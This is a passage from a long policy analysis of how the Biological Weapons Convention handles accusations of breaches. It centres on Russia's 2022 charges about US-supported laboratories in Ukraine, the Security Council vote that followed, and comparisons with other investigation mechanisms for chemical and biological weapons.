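India avoided discussing the evidence. In *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (2022), its delegation said that the countries concerned should settle such matters through consultation and cooperation, as the treaty provides. It called for negotiations on a binding protocol with a verification system, and warned against undermining peaceful work in biology. This position is hard to fault and offended neither Russia nor the United States, but India did not say what to do when consultation has already failed.

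China was the only country to join Russia. Its ambassador argued that Ukraine and the United States had left some of Russia's questions unanswered in Geneva, so Russia was entitled to bring them to the Council. He said a fair and transparent investigation could settle the concerns and strengthen the treaty, but he did not say that the charge was true. The Trench suggests a less public motive, which is that if later cases had followed Russia's model, China would have had a permanent place on every commission, including one investigating China.

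These countries differed over how much an accuser has to show before anyone investigates. For China, it was enough that questions remained, so Russia could pass the test by raising more, as it had in Geneva. Ghana asked for "a compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to support the charge unless someone rebuts it. Russia's documents probably didn't meet that standard, which is close to Norway's probable cause. Ghana's test is much better than the one in the text of Article VI, because it doesn't require the accuser to have already proved the breach.

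After the vote, several elected members said that an accuser should not simply resubmit evidence that had failed to convince an earlier meeting. The Trench proposes making this a rule, under which a party could not base a complaint on documents that another consultative body had found "inconclusive, deficient or insufficient". The rule is attractive in Russia's case but dangerous in general, because a guilty state can make any evidence inconclusive at a consultative meeting by refusing to agree with it. The rule would then bar an honest accuser from the Council because it had tried consultation first.

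A proposal for an independent inquiry might have attracted more support. At the meeting on 27 October, Gabon had called for an impartial and independent inquiry, Ghana had wanted internationally recognised bodies to establish the facts, and Kenya had seemed open to an investigation. To reach nine votes, Russia and China would have needed all seven elected members from outside Europe. That was unlikely, because Brazil and Mexico thought that the conditions for an investigation had not been met. But if the proposal had won nine votes, the United States or one of its allies would have had to veto an independent inquiry into a charge against the United States. That veto would have been far more useful to Russia as propaganda than a draft that received two votes.

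Russia blamed the West for the result. According to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, Russian delegate Dmitry Polyansky accused Western countries of showing "that the law does not apply to them", referring to the duty to cooperate in an investigation. That duty applies only once the Council has started an investigation, so it did not oblige any country to vote for one.

### Whether the vote was procedural

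Any nine members can decide procedural questions, such as what to put on the agenda, and the veto does not apply to them. Zanders argues that the vote on 2 November was procedural. If so, the three votes against were not vetoes, and a similar proposal could pass in future even if a permanent member voted against it.

Zanders bases this partly on how the Council's president, Ghana's ambassador, announced the result. According to The Trench, when a permanent member defeats a substantive proposal, the president says that the Council has not adopted it "owing to the negative vote of a permanent member". This time the president said that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes". Zanders takes this as a sign that the Council was treating the matter as procedural.

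But the number of votes explains the wording equally well. A substantive proposal can also fail because too few members support it, and Russia's had only two of the nine votes it needed. The three votes against did not defeat the draft, so the president had no reason to mention them. Security Council Report had noted in its briefing for the meeting that a permanent member's vote against a proposal is not a veto if fewer than nine members vote in favour. The wording would have been informative only if at least seven more members had voted in favour.

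Zanders's second argument does not depend on the president's words. Russia lodged a complaint, but it asked the Council to meet on the draft resolution rather than on the complaint. The draft only created a commission and named its members. He concludes that the Council never considered the substance of the charge.

The Council did not rule on the charge, but deciding to investigate a state is still a serious step, since it triggers the duty to cooperate and may lead to sanctions. Hoffberger-Pippan and Pippan report that lawyers now generally treat any Council decision to investigate a dispute as substantive. However, diplomats from several elected members told Zanders that they agreed with him, while at least one permanent member's lawyers had concluded that the draft was substantive.

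The consequences of his reading also count against it. If an investigation were a procedural matter, any nine members could order one into China, Russia or the United States, and the main defect of Article VI would disappear. The permanent members have guarded their veto closely since 1945, and three of them are unlikely to have given it up in a case against one of them without anybody remarking on it. The vote was almost certainly substantive.

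### The duty to abstain

The UN Charter already contains a rule that could limit the veto in such cases. Article 27(3), which gives the permanent members their veto, also provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. The rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force.

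The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting in the Security Council dates from a compromise between the countries that founded the UN. Britain and the United States held that no state should judge its own case, even when the Council was considering force. The Soviet Union wanted no such limit on its veto. Under the compromise, a party must abstain only while the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully.

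Hoffberger-Pippan and Pippan argue that a complaint under the BWC will normally fall within the abstention rule. Article 34, in Chapter VI, expressly lets the Council investigate a dispute to see whether it could endanger peace, and a complaint usually arises from a dispute between two parties over whether one has broken the treaty. Russia's draft contained none of the usual language of Chapter VII. On this view, both Russia and the United States should have abstained on 2 November.

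Neither Russia nor the United States abstained, and nobody seems to have expected them to. Hoffberger-Pippan and Pippan cite 12 cases between 1946 and 1960 in which members followed the abstention rule. Britain abstained in 1947 over its dispute with Egypt, and Argentina in 1960 over Israel's abduction of the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from its territory. Since then the Council has almost always ignored the rule. In 1976 France vetoed a resolution about its own referendum on the island of Mayotte. When other members protested, the Council's president told them that they should have objected before the vote. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and only Norway pointed out that Russia should have abstained.

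Hoffberger-Pippan and Pippan argue that the rule has not lapsed through disuse, because a rule lapses only if states generally accept that it has, and governments have kept invoking this one. Libya did so in 1992, Australia in 2014, Ukraine in 2016 and Germany in 2023. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, also links the rule's recent importance to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

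The rule may be valid, but it is very hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. A permanent member can probably veto that determination. The member might claim that the Council faces a "situation" rather than a dispute, that the Council is acting under Chapter VII, or, only if it suits its case, that the matter is procedural. The Council has never formally voted on any of these preliminary questions, so nobody knows whether a determined majority could overcome such a veto.

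The rule would not have changed the result on 2 November. If Russia and the United States had both abstained, the draft would have had one vote in favour, two against and 12 abstentions. Britain and France, which were allies of the accused but not parties to the dispute, would have vetoed the draft even if it had won nine votes.

The United States could therefore have abstained at no risk, citing Article 27(3), and challenged Russia to do the same. Hoffberger-Pippan and Pippan regard this as a missed opportunity to start a debate about the rule, and think Washington held back because others could later have used the precedent against it. That motive is plausible, and the other permanent members share it.

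The duty to abstain would matter most when the accused is a permanent member with no ally among the other four. The Soviet Union was in roughly that position in 1980, when the United States was asking about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. If the United States had complained to the Council and both governments had abstained, Britain, China, France and the ten elected members would have decided the matter. Those three permanent members had little reason to protect the Soviet Union, and nine votes would have been enough to order an investigation. The Soviet Union could still have refused to let the investigators in, and it could have vetoed any later sanctions because they would have fallen under Chapter VII.

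## What the unresolved charges did to the treaty

Russia had wanted a Security Council commission to report in time for the treaty's ninth review conference, which opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022. The Council rejected the commission less than four weeks before the conference, so the charge was still unresolved when the parties met. They were there to review how every article of the treaty was working, including the two that Russia had just used.

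### A conference without a declaration

A review conference normally ends with a final declaration that covers the treaty article by article. The procedure for consultative meetings comes from earlier declarations, so the conference was the natural place to fix it. Delegates could have settled, for instance, how to choose a chair or whether an accuser may add questions partway through a meeting.

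They adopted no declaration. Zanders reports that Russia blocked any mention in the final document of the consultative meeting, the Security Council meeting and their outcomes. As a result, he writes, the treaty received no formal review of its operation.

Shortly before it objected, Russia had let similar wording through elsewhere. On 1 November the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its yearly resolution on the treaty without a vote. According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, a new paragraph recorded that Russia had requested the consultative meeting and presented its questions, that Ukraine and the United States had responded, and that the parties had reached no consensus. This wording was fair to Russia, but the next day Russia lost a vote in the Council, and any complete account then had to include that defeat. The defeat probably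 changed Russia's mind, though Russia may also have wanted to avoid a text that treated the matter as finished.

Russia had already raised its unresolved charge in the same committee, during a vote on a different matter. That autumn, 182 states backed a resolution supporting the Geneva Protocol, while Israel and the United States abstained, as they usually do. In its explanation of vote, Russia argued that the American position confirmed the need for Ukraine and the United States to "disclose their bioweapons programs". The United States had been abstaining for years, so its abstention was not evidence about Ukraine.

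The conference's main negotiating committee met nearly a dozen times in Geneva and went through the treaty article by article, but delegates could not agree on a text. They published the committee's report separately. At the last meeting, they also failed to agree on a draft final declaration. The document they adopted on 16 December has two parts instead of the usual three.

For accusations, losing the article-by-article review mattered more than losing the solemn declaration, the conference's general political statement, because any new understanding of Articles V and VI would have gone in the review. Guthrie, whom Lentzos quotes, thought that losing the declaration was perhaps more serious, which may be true for the treaty's standing.

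The failure had other causes besides Russia's charge. From 2017 to 2020 the parties had discussed how to strengthen the treaty, but the conference could report only that its consideration of those discussions was "inconclusive". Before the conference, Australia had called it a chance to break a two-decade stalemate. Without the dispute over Ukraine, the parties might still have agreed on very little, but they would probably have produced some kind of declaration, since they had done so at each of the three previous conferences.

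Russia also left the Eastern European Group during the conference and formed a new regional group "consisting of one country". The parties recorded that this group would function on the same footing as the others. Russia said its move set no precedent and applied only to this treaty. But the parties use the regional groups to share out posts, so Russia may now expect for itself the standing that other governments share with their whole region.

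The choice of president for the ninth review conference could also matter in a future dispute. The non-aligned group was due to preside but gave up its turn, while keeping its right to preside over the tenth conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini of Italy took the post. If the parties again choose the country that presided over the last review conference, Italy would chair any consultative meeting held before the tenth. Russia would then have to bring any charge about Ukraine before a chair from a NATO country.

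The parties did agree to meet for three days every year and to set up the working group on strengthening the convention. Bencini called this "as far as we could go", and argued that it was vital to keep a forum where all countries could look for shared solutions. That was a fair defence, but the result was thin because it left Articles V and VI as they had been before Russia used them.

### Sixty days of talks

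The working group has 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026 to develop measures for strengthening the treaty, including "possible legally-binding measures". Its mandate covers seven subjects:

- cooperation and assistance under Article X;
- developments in science and technology;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII;
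- organisation and finance.

The list names Articles VII and X but not V or VI. The omission is surprising because the parties created the group only three months after the consultative meeting. The subject had also come up in April 2022, when the parties were preparing for the conference and their vice-chairs highlighted both consultation and the investigation of possible breaches in a summary. Delegates can still discuss both under compliance and verification, but that is the subject on which governments have disagreed longest.

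In August 2023 Russia brought its questions back to the working group, almost a year after the meeting that was supposed to deal with them. It claimed that a party can invoke Article V without limit.

The claim has some support in the text, since Article V does not limit how often a party can raise a problem and the parties have set no deadline for closing a dispute. Some freedom to ask again is also useful. After the Soviet Union gave a false answer about Sverdlovsk in 1980, a rule allowing only one consultation on each subject would have protected it from further consultation on the matter for the next 12 years.

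Responding becomes difficult when an accuser returns with the same questions and documents. Ukraine can answer again, which takes time and specialists during a war, or refer to its earlier answers, which Russia can present as a refusal. A government that wanted to know more about one laboratory would normally narrow its questions after the first round rather than repeat them.

By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had only five negotiating days left. Delegates had moved into smaller groups to look for compromises, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They made progress on a proposed mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including how often it would report to the parties, but remained far apart on transfer controls. Some governments wanted easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful work, while others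 wanted to protect their right to refuse transfers that could help someone make a weapon.

The progress NTI describes does not extend to Article V or VI. The draft report would leave verification to another working group, so a state accused in 2027 would probably face much the same procedure as Ukraine did in 2022.

In an interview with the Russian state news service Sputnik Brasil, *Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial* (2026), the group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, argued that strengthening the treaty requires consensus. He is right about the rules, since the group can recommend nothing without consensus. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, must therefore both approve any change to how the parties handle accusations. Each would judge a new rule partly by how that rule would have affected its own case.

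### Gabbard's announcement

On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced what she called new evidence about American funding of foreign laboratories. She presented US work in Ukraine as a scandal, though the government had published information about that work and defended it in 2022.

In *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), ODNI stated that the US government had long funded more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. It said many had worked with dangerous pathogens, in some cases through gain-of-function research, which alters a microbe in ways that can make it more dangerous. Gabbard accused politicians, health professionals and Biden administration officials of lying about the laboratories' existence.

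The specific concern about Ukraine in the press release is that the war might expose laboratories to attack, seizure or damage, which also worried Nuland in 2022. The release does not mention biological weapons or allege that the United States or Ukraine broke the treaty.

Some of Gabbard's critics attributed a stronger claim to her. The Washington news site NOTUS reported that she had released documents to support the theory that the United States secretly funded the manufacture of biological weapons. But in the passages NOTUS quotes from her video, Gabbard speaks of "bio labs" and gain-of-function research, not weapons. She revived a story that many people associate with weapons, and she must have known how they would hear it, but she did not make the accusation herself.

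### What the four slides contain

Gabbard's office published four slides as evidence, which she had declassified on 23 April, seven weeks before the announcement. The pages in ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026) are numbered 10, 2, 3 and 5, so they probably come from longer presentations.

The first concerns a veterinary institute in Kharkiv that had received American support. According to the EurAsian Times, US analysts judged that it "probably houses at least some dangerous pathogens" and was almost certainly vulnerable to Russian information operations, seizure or damage. They were also concerned about safety in areas where staff handled *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis. The slide mentions that Russia had accused the United States of weapons work in a basement laboratory there, but this does not mean the analysts agreed.

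The second slide is headed "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported" and lists pathogens including anthrax, plague and Ebola. The third gives the costs of four laboratories, totaling about $9.3 million. The most expensive, at $3.5 million, was at the anti-plague institute in Odessa, whose collection Russia had complained about in 2022. The slide cites the US embassy's website on whether two of the four had permits to work with dangerous pathogens, so an investigator could find that information without access to secret files.

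The fourth slide alleges a "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry". The abbreviation BW, for biological weapons or biological warfare, makes the slides more alarming than their contents justify. On the second slide it describes pathogens left from the Soviet era, and on the fourth it refers to biological weapons defence, which the treaty allows. According to the fourth slide, the United States also paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genomes of avian influenza and other highly infectious viruses. Reading a virus's genome is ordinary public health work and does not in itself make the virus more dangerous.

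The slides therefore show that the United States paid for laboratories in Ukraine, that some Ukrainian laboratories kept dangerous microbes, and that at least one had safety problems. Gabbard had not uncovered a secret. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) pointed out that a Pentagon fact sheet from March 2022 had already given the number of supported sites and put spending at about $200 million. If anything, the safety problems are a reason a foreign government might offer help.

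The documents do not support a charge of weapons work, because they describe no order to make a weapon, no large-scale production of agents and no equipment for spreading them. They also do not support everything Gabbard claimed. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found no reference in them to 120 laboratories in over 30 countries or to gain-of-function research. DTRA denies sponsoring any gain-of-function research in its Ukrainian programme. Gabbard's office might have meant work in another country or work funded by another agency, but it did not identify any.

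The press release's point about openness is stronger, because the yearly American reports under the treaty have gaps. But publishing an incomplete report is a much smaller fault than hiding a network of laboratories.

### Evidence that travelled in a circle

The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, noted that none of the material in the slides came from a finished intelligence assessment. One slide was a draft memo with unresolved comments in its margins. The newsletter also reported that the last two slides came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing, as the American activist Laura Loomer had pointed out on X.

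Much of the underlying information, including budget figures and a contractor's work, seems to have been American originally. Russia put it in a briefing about weapons. ODNI then published the slides under its own logo, and Russian media could cite them as American evidence. A reader who saw both the briefing and the release might think two governments had reached the same conclusion independently, when one had copied from the other.

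On the day of the release, RT, a Russian state broadcaster, said the documents confirmed Russia's claims that the laboratories were "working with potential bioweapons". Its report, reposted as Russia Herald's *US publishes docs on dangerous Ukrainian biolabs*, was a few lines long and ended by promising more details. The quoted phrase also describes many ordinary public health laboratories, so the documents could confirm it without confirming Russia's charge.

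DisinfoWatch, which tracks foreign disinformation, found public evidence of biological research in Ukraine and of American support for laboratory safety, but none of weapons production. Russian accounts conflate the three. DisinfoWatch also noted that the first slide warned of Russian propaganda about the Kharkiv institute, and that Gabbard's release then amplified that propaganda.

Al Mauroni, a former US defence official who had worked on biological defence, called the release a "nothing burger". That is a reasonable judgement of its contents, but Russia could still use it. In another consultative meeting, Russia could cite the accused country's own intelligence chief, and the American delegation would have to explain why her slides did not mean what Russia claimed.

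### The answer Ukraine could not give

Ukraine's foreign ministry replied on 13 June, calling the claims groundless and denying that Ukraine had ever developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons (Kutielieva and Tyshchenko, 2026, *Kyiv comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs" in Ukraine*). It described the work with the United States as ordinary civilian cooperation on disease surveillance, diagnostics and laboratory safety. The article also lists errors on the map in the slides: Gabbard's office had put Kyiv in the wrong place, marked laboratories in Russian-occupied Crimea, and treated Zakarpattia, a region, as a city.

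The ministry said that Ukraine had supplied all the relevant data during the 2022 consultation, and urged people to rely on "the outcomes of international consultations and verified facts". The parties had officially reached no consensus in that consultation, which weakened Ukraine's appeal to its outcome. Ukraine could cite the 42 governments that rejected the charge, but not a decision by the parties or a report by investigators who had visited Kharkiv.

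The ministry also said that Russia's accusations had been "repeatedly debunked at the international level". Many specialists and governments had examined Russia's documents and found them unconvincing, but the treaty's procedures had not established that the accusations were false. When nobody has been able to clear an innocent state, it is tempted to exaggerate how far it has been cleared, and its accuser can then correct the exaggeration.

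### Reach and belief

The claim had an American audience long before Gabbard's release. The television host Tucker Carlson promoted it on Fox News in 2022, followers of the QAnon conspiracy movement spread it, and Gabbard, then out of office, amplified it that year. CBS News televised a visit to one of the laboratories, but the claim persisted.

These events show that the claim reached many people, but not how many believed it, since someone may watch a broadcast or share a post without accepting it. A person who tells a pollster that the United States funded biological laboratories in Ukraine is correct, so a useful survey would have to ask separately whether those laboratories made weapons. It would also have to ask whether the respondent had heard the claim before the interviewer mentioned it.

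Governments' reactions have been easier to observe than the public's, and Russia persuaded few governments. But a charge that fails to persuade diplomats can still persuade many other people, because diplomats read the working papers and may have a scientist to consult, while most people see the story in a headline or a short video.

Matt Field, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told NOTUS that Gabbard's announcement was "another chapter" in the use of such theories to cast doubt on American research funding abroad. His comment suggests that the claim has lasted because it served different purposes. Russia used it to justify an invasion, and Gabbard used it to support President Trump's policy of ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. People with no interest in defending Russia's war could repeat the claim because it fitted their suspicions about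 the origins of Covid-19 or about health officials. Refuting Russia's account of Ukraine would not necessarily remove those suspicions.

### The cost to laboratory cooperation

Article X encourages the kind of help Russia presented as evidence of a breach. Such help can also build trust between countries. Zanders describes American medical research units in Africa, South America and South-East Asia whose work with local scientists could continue even when diplomatic relations broke down. If governments come to see foreign support as a political risk, they may lose this contact between scientists as well as the equipment.

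The clearest recent setback concerns the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1993. It supports civilian research and trains people to reduce biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological dangers. Russia has repeatedly accused it of helping to develop biological weapons. In January 2026 the Trump administration decided to withdraw the United States from the centre, and Russian state media welcomed the decision enthusiastically, according to that month's Pandora Report (2026).

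The US decision to leave the centre is weak evidence that Russia's accusation worked. The centre was one of 66 international organisations that President Trump ordered the United States to leave, and most had nothing to do with laboratories. The administration might well have left even if Russia had never mentioned the centre, though Russia still got a result it wanted.

Gabbard's announcement affected cooperation more directly. She instructed US intelligence agencies to collect more information on the foreign laboratories, and her office said the agencies were already finding details of clinical trials that raised ethical, financial and security concerns. A health ministry considering an American offer of equipment would have reason to ask whether accepting it would also bring American spying. Russia has long alleged that military and intelligence interests lie behind these laboratories,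 and it can now cite her instruction, which is a fact.

The wider effect is difficult to measure because a government that turns down a grant to avoid trouble with Russia may never give its reason, and a scientist who drops a joint study of animal disease may simply choose another subject. Ukraine has had more trouble over this cooperation than any other country, but in its June reply the foreign ministry defended the programmes and said that Ukraine remained committed to international cooperation.

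## Whether independent investigators would have settled the charges

After both disputes, participants concluded that the treaty needed investigators. Soutar wrote in 1997 that the experience showed the need for an effective protocol, and in 2022 India and many of the neutral governments asked for a verification system. Investigators already exist for alleged attacks and for chemical weapons, so they can be judged by their record.

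### Experts for alleged attacks

The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. The General Assembly asked him to do so in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement, known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism, in 1988. Any UN member can request an investigation. The Secretary-General decides whether to start one, so no permanent member of the Council can veto it.

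The mechanism has no permanent staff. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, and UNODA keeps the list, which in 2022 held about 500 experts, 40 consultants and 80 laboratories. The Secretary-General picks a team from the list. Its members visit the site, question witnesses and take samples, and the Secretary-General passes their report to UN members. But the team needs the consent of whoever controls the site.

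The UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism covers attacks but not laboratory work because the General Assembly tied it to the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their manufacture. Cuba alleged an attack, so it could have asked for a team in 1997, and the team would have needed only Cuba's consent to search the farms of Matanzas. But the United States held the aeroplane and its maintenance records, and could have refused to show them. The team might have established when the insects arrived without learning whether the aeroplane could have carried them.

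Russia's charge of 2022 concerned only laboratory work, so it fell outside this mandate however good the evidence was.

The Secretary-General has used the mechanism three times, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013. All three cases concerned chemical weapons. The team in Mozambique reported that it could not conclude that anyone had used a chemical agent, and the team in Azerbaijan saw no evidence of chemical weapons. No team has investigated an alleged biological attack, which would probably be harder, since an outbreak of disease can look the same whether it is natural or deliberate.

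### The appeal of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 Russia and 17 other states called on the Secretary-General to organise a review of the mechanism's rules. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) lists the others as Algeria, Belarus, Bolivia, Burkina Faso, Burundi, the Central African Republic, China, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mali, Nicaragua, Niger, Tajikistan and Venezuela. Five of them had also backed Russia at the consultative meeting in 2022. Cuba backed Russia at that meeting but did not sign the 2026 call.

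The rules date from 1989, and the General Assembly approved them in 1990. According to a Chinese news report on the appeal, *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026), the 18 states argued that science had advanced since then and that terrorists now posed new chemical and biological threats. They acknowledged that experts had updated some technical appendices in 2007.

The request is partly reasonable, because nobody had sequenced the whole genome of a bacterium in 1989, and today that would be one of the first things an investigator did with a bacterial sample. China has nominated experts and laboratories to the list and organised tests of laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024, so the request is not simply an attack on the mechanism.

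Other governments still have reason to be wary. Russia proposed a resolution with a similar aim in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2020 and lost. The mechanism's main advantage is that the Secretary-General can act without the Council's permission, and a review could give states that dislike this power a chance to end it. Neither news report on the appeal names a rule that the 18 want to change, so it is too early to say whether they intend to end it. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

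### Inspections at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to what Russia's charge would have required. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its own inspectors, and any party can request a "challenge inspection" of any place on another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, but the accuser has to name the place, say which obligation it thinks the other party has broken, and supply the information behind its suspicion.

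The negotiators knew that a government might use such requests to harass a rival or look for commercial secrets, so they gave the OPCW's Executive Council 12 hours to stop any request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping a request takes the votes of three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

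The accused state can protect its secrets through what the treaty calls managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. But it must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. If it withholds full access, it must offer some other way of answering the suspicion. The Executive Council then reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether the accuser should pay for it.

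No government has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, although governments have often accused each other of keeping chemical weapons. An accuser may prefer to make the charge in a speech, because requesting an inspection could reveal how it came to suspect a particular building. The request could also embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing, either because there were no weapons or because someone had moved them.

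As a result, nobody knows how well the filter against abuse would work. The way governments divided in 2022 is a rough guide to how it would have handled Russia's charge. Of the 87 governments at the consultative meeting, not counting Russia and the two accused countries, 42 rejected the allegations, slightly less than half. If a council had divided the same way, the opponents would have been well short of the three-quarters needed to block an inspection, and inspectors would have gone to the laboratory Russia named. Some of those opponents might have welcomed an inspection because they expected it to clear Ukraine.

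### What the draft protocol would have added

The protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have given the BWC similar powers. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote an assessment from that July which found that the protocol and the chemical treaty had the same "basic architecture", apart from the treaty's provisions on existing weapons and the factories that made them. Dando and Whitby supported the protocol and belonged to the Bradford University project that produced the assessment.

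The final draft provided for two kinds of investigation. In a field investigation, experts would have gone to the scene of an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease. In a facility investigation, they would have gone to a named laboratory or factory. Field investigations would have covered more than the Secretary-General's Mechanism does, since a government could have requested one for an outbreak like Sverdlovsk's without claiming that anybody had used a weapon.

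The draft made facility investigations harder to start than challenge inspections under the chemical treaty. A majority of the new organisation's executive council would have had to approve each investigation, whereas a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the chemical treaty's council object. The draft's rule would have protected drug companies and defence laboratories from nuisance requests, but it would also have let a state with enough friends on the council avoid investigation.

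The same charge could therefore have passed one test and failed the other. If governments had divided as they did in 2022, and all 12 neutral governments had joined Russia's eight supporters in voting for an investigation, Russia would still have lost a majority vote by 20 to 42. It could then have told the public that the treaty's members had blocked an inquiry, a claim similar to the one it made after the Security Council vote. A rule that makes inspections easy to start would have sent experts into Ukrainian laboratories on weak evidence, but it would have denied Russia that argument.

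Donald Mahley, who had defended the United States against Cuba's charge in 1997, also announced the American rejection of the protocol. In a 2010 account of the talks, which Dando and Whitby also quote, he wrote that senior American leaders had never made the protocol a priority and that officials had found fault with other countries' proposals without working out alternatives. His account suggests that the United States never seriously tried to find out what would work, though it does not show that the protocol would have.

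### Syria: findings that Russia rejected

The Syrian case shows most clearly what investigators can achieve against a determined opponent. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical attack by rebels, and other governments then reported attacks by Syrian forces. The UN team was in Damascus on 21 August when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. The inspectors reached the area within days, took samples and confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. Russia called their report one-sided and blamed the rebels.

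Two years later the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a joint UN and OPCW investigation that could name those responsible. Its investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent, so they found against more than one party to the war.

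Russia vetoed the renewal of this investigation on 24 October 2017, two days before the findings on Khan Shaykhun came out. It vetoed two more attempts in November, and the investigation ended.

Russia had some fair criticisms. The investigators had judged Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit and relied on samples that other people had collected. They visited the air base the aircraft had allegedly taken off from but took no samples there. A government that wanted a better answer could have pressed the investigators to fill those gaps, and Russia did support a rival text that would have sent them back. When that text won little support, Russia preferred no investigation to the existing one.

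After the vetoes, the members of the chemical treaty voted in June 2018 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers. They could do this because they decide by vote and no member has a veto. The OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Under the BWC, Russia or Syria could have blocked both decisions by withholding consensus.

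President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors back in. They have since confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The bombs' survival suggests that Assad's government had not given up everything in 2014, as the inspectors had long suspected. In July 2026 the members restored Syria's vote, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

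A country that broadly accepts the OPCW's findings can also hamper its investigations by not paying its dues, much as Russia tried to stop investigations it disliked with vetoes. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was short of a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributed this largely to missing American payments and reported that the OPCW might have to pause its work on Syria's munitions. The United States had also stopped its own funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

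Russia has not given up on the OPCW either. It has asked the organisation to send experts to Russia to examine its claims that Ukrainian forces use toxic chemicals, and a Russian diplomat said on 25 November 2026 that Russia and the OPCW were discussing a visit (Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026)). Russia made the request under a technical assistance clause, so the experts would visit Russia and see what their hosts chose to show them. Russia also says it has found a system for producing toxic substances inside Ukraine. A challenge inspection there would be the obvious way to test that claim.

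### Georgia: a visit that Russia declined

In 2018 Georgia invited other parties to the BWC to examine the Lugar laboratory outside Tbilisi, though no treaty required it to. Russia had been making accusations about the laboratory for years. Several parties have held such exercises, in which foreign specialists visit a laboratory and discuss its work with the staff. The visitors to the Lugar laboratory reported no sign of weapons work, and Georgia briefed the BWC's members on the results later that year.

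Russia declined the invitation. The Trench gives its reason, which was that these visits have no formal status under the convention.

This objection is accurate and has some force. The host decides whom to invite, when they come and which rooms they see, so a guilty government could stage a convincing visit. But Russia could have sent its own specialists, asked to see whatever it suspected, and published a list of anything Georgia refused to show. If Georgia had hidden something, Russia would have had better evidence than it ever produced. If Russia expected the laboratory to be ordinary, staying away was safer, because its own experts' findings would have supported Georgia.

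Russia might have attended if the specialists' visit to Georgia had been a formal inspection, since refusing would have been harder to explain. But its reaction to the official findings on Syria suggests that it would then have looked for faults in the result. The visit still helped Georgia, which could afterwards refer other governments to what the specialists had seen. Ukraine had nothing comparable to offer for most of its laboratories in 2022.

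### Yellow rain: a charge that was wrong but not invented

Investigators might help when an accusation begins as a mistake, even if Russia's conduct over Syria and Georgia suggests that some accusers don't want the truth. The United States made such a mistake in September 1981, when Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, accused Soviet-backed forces of spraying toxins on villages and fighters in Laos and Cambodia. The US government eventually listed about 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1982.

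*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how evidence that had looked substantial was discredited when other people checked it. Refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, had described a yellow rain falling from aircraft and handed in leaves covered with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota had reported that some samples contained trichothecenes, toxins that certain fungi make.

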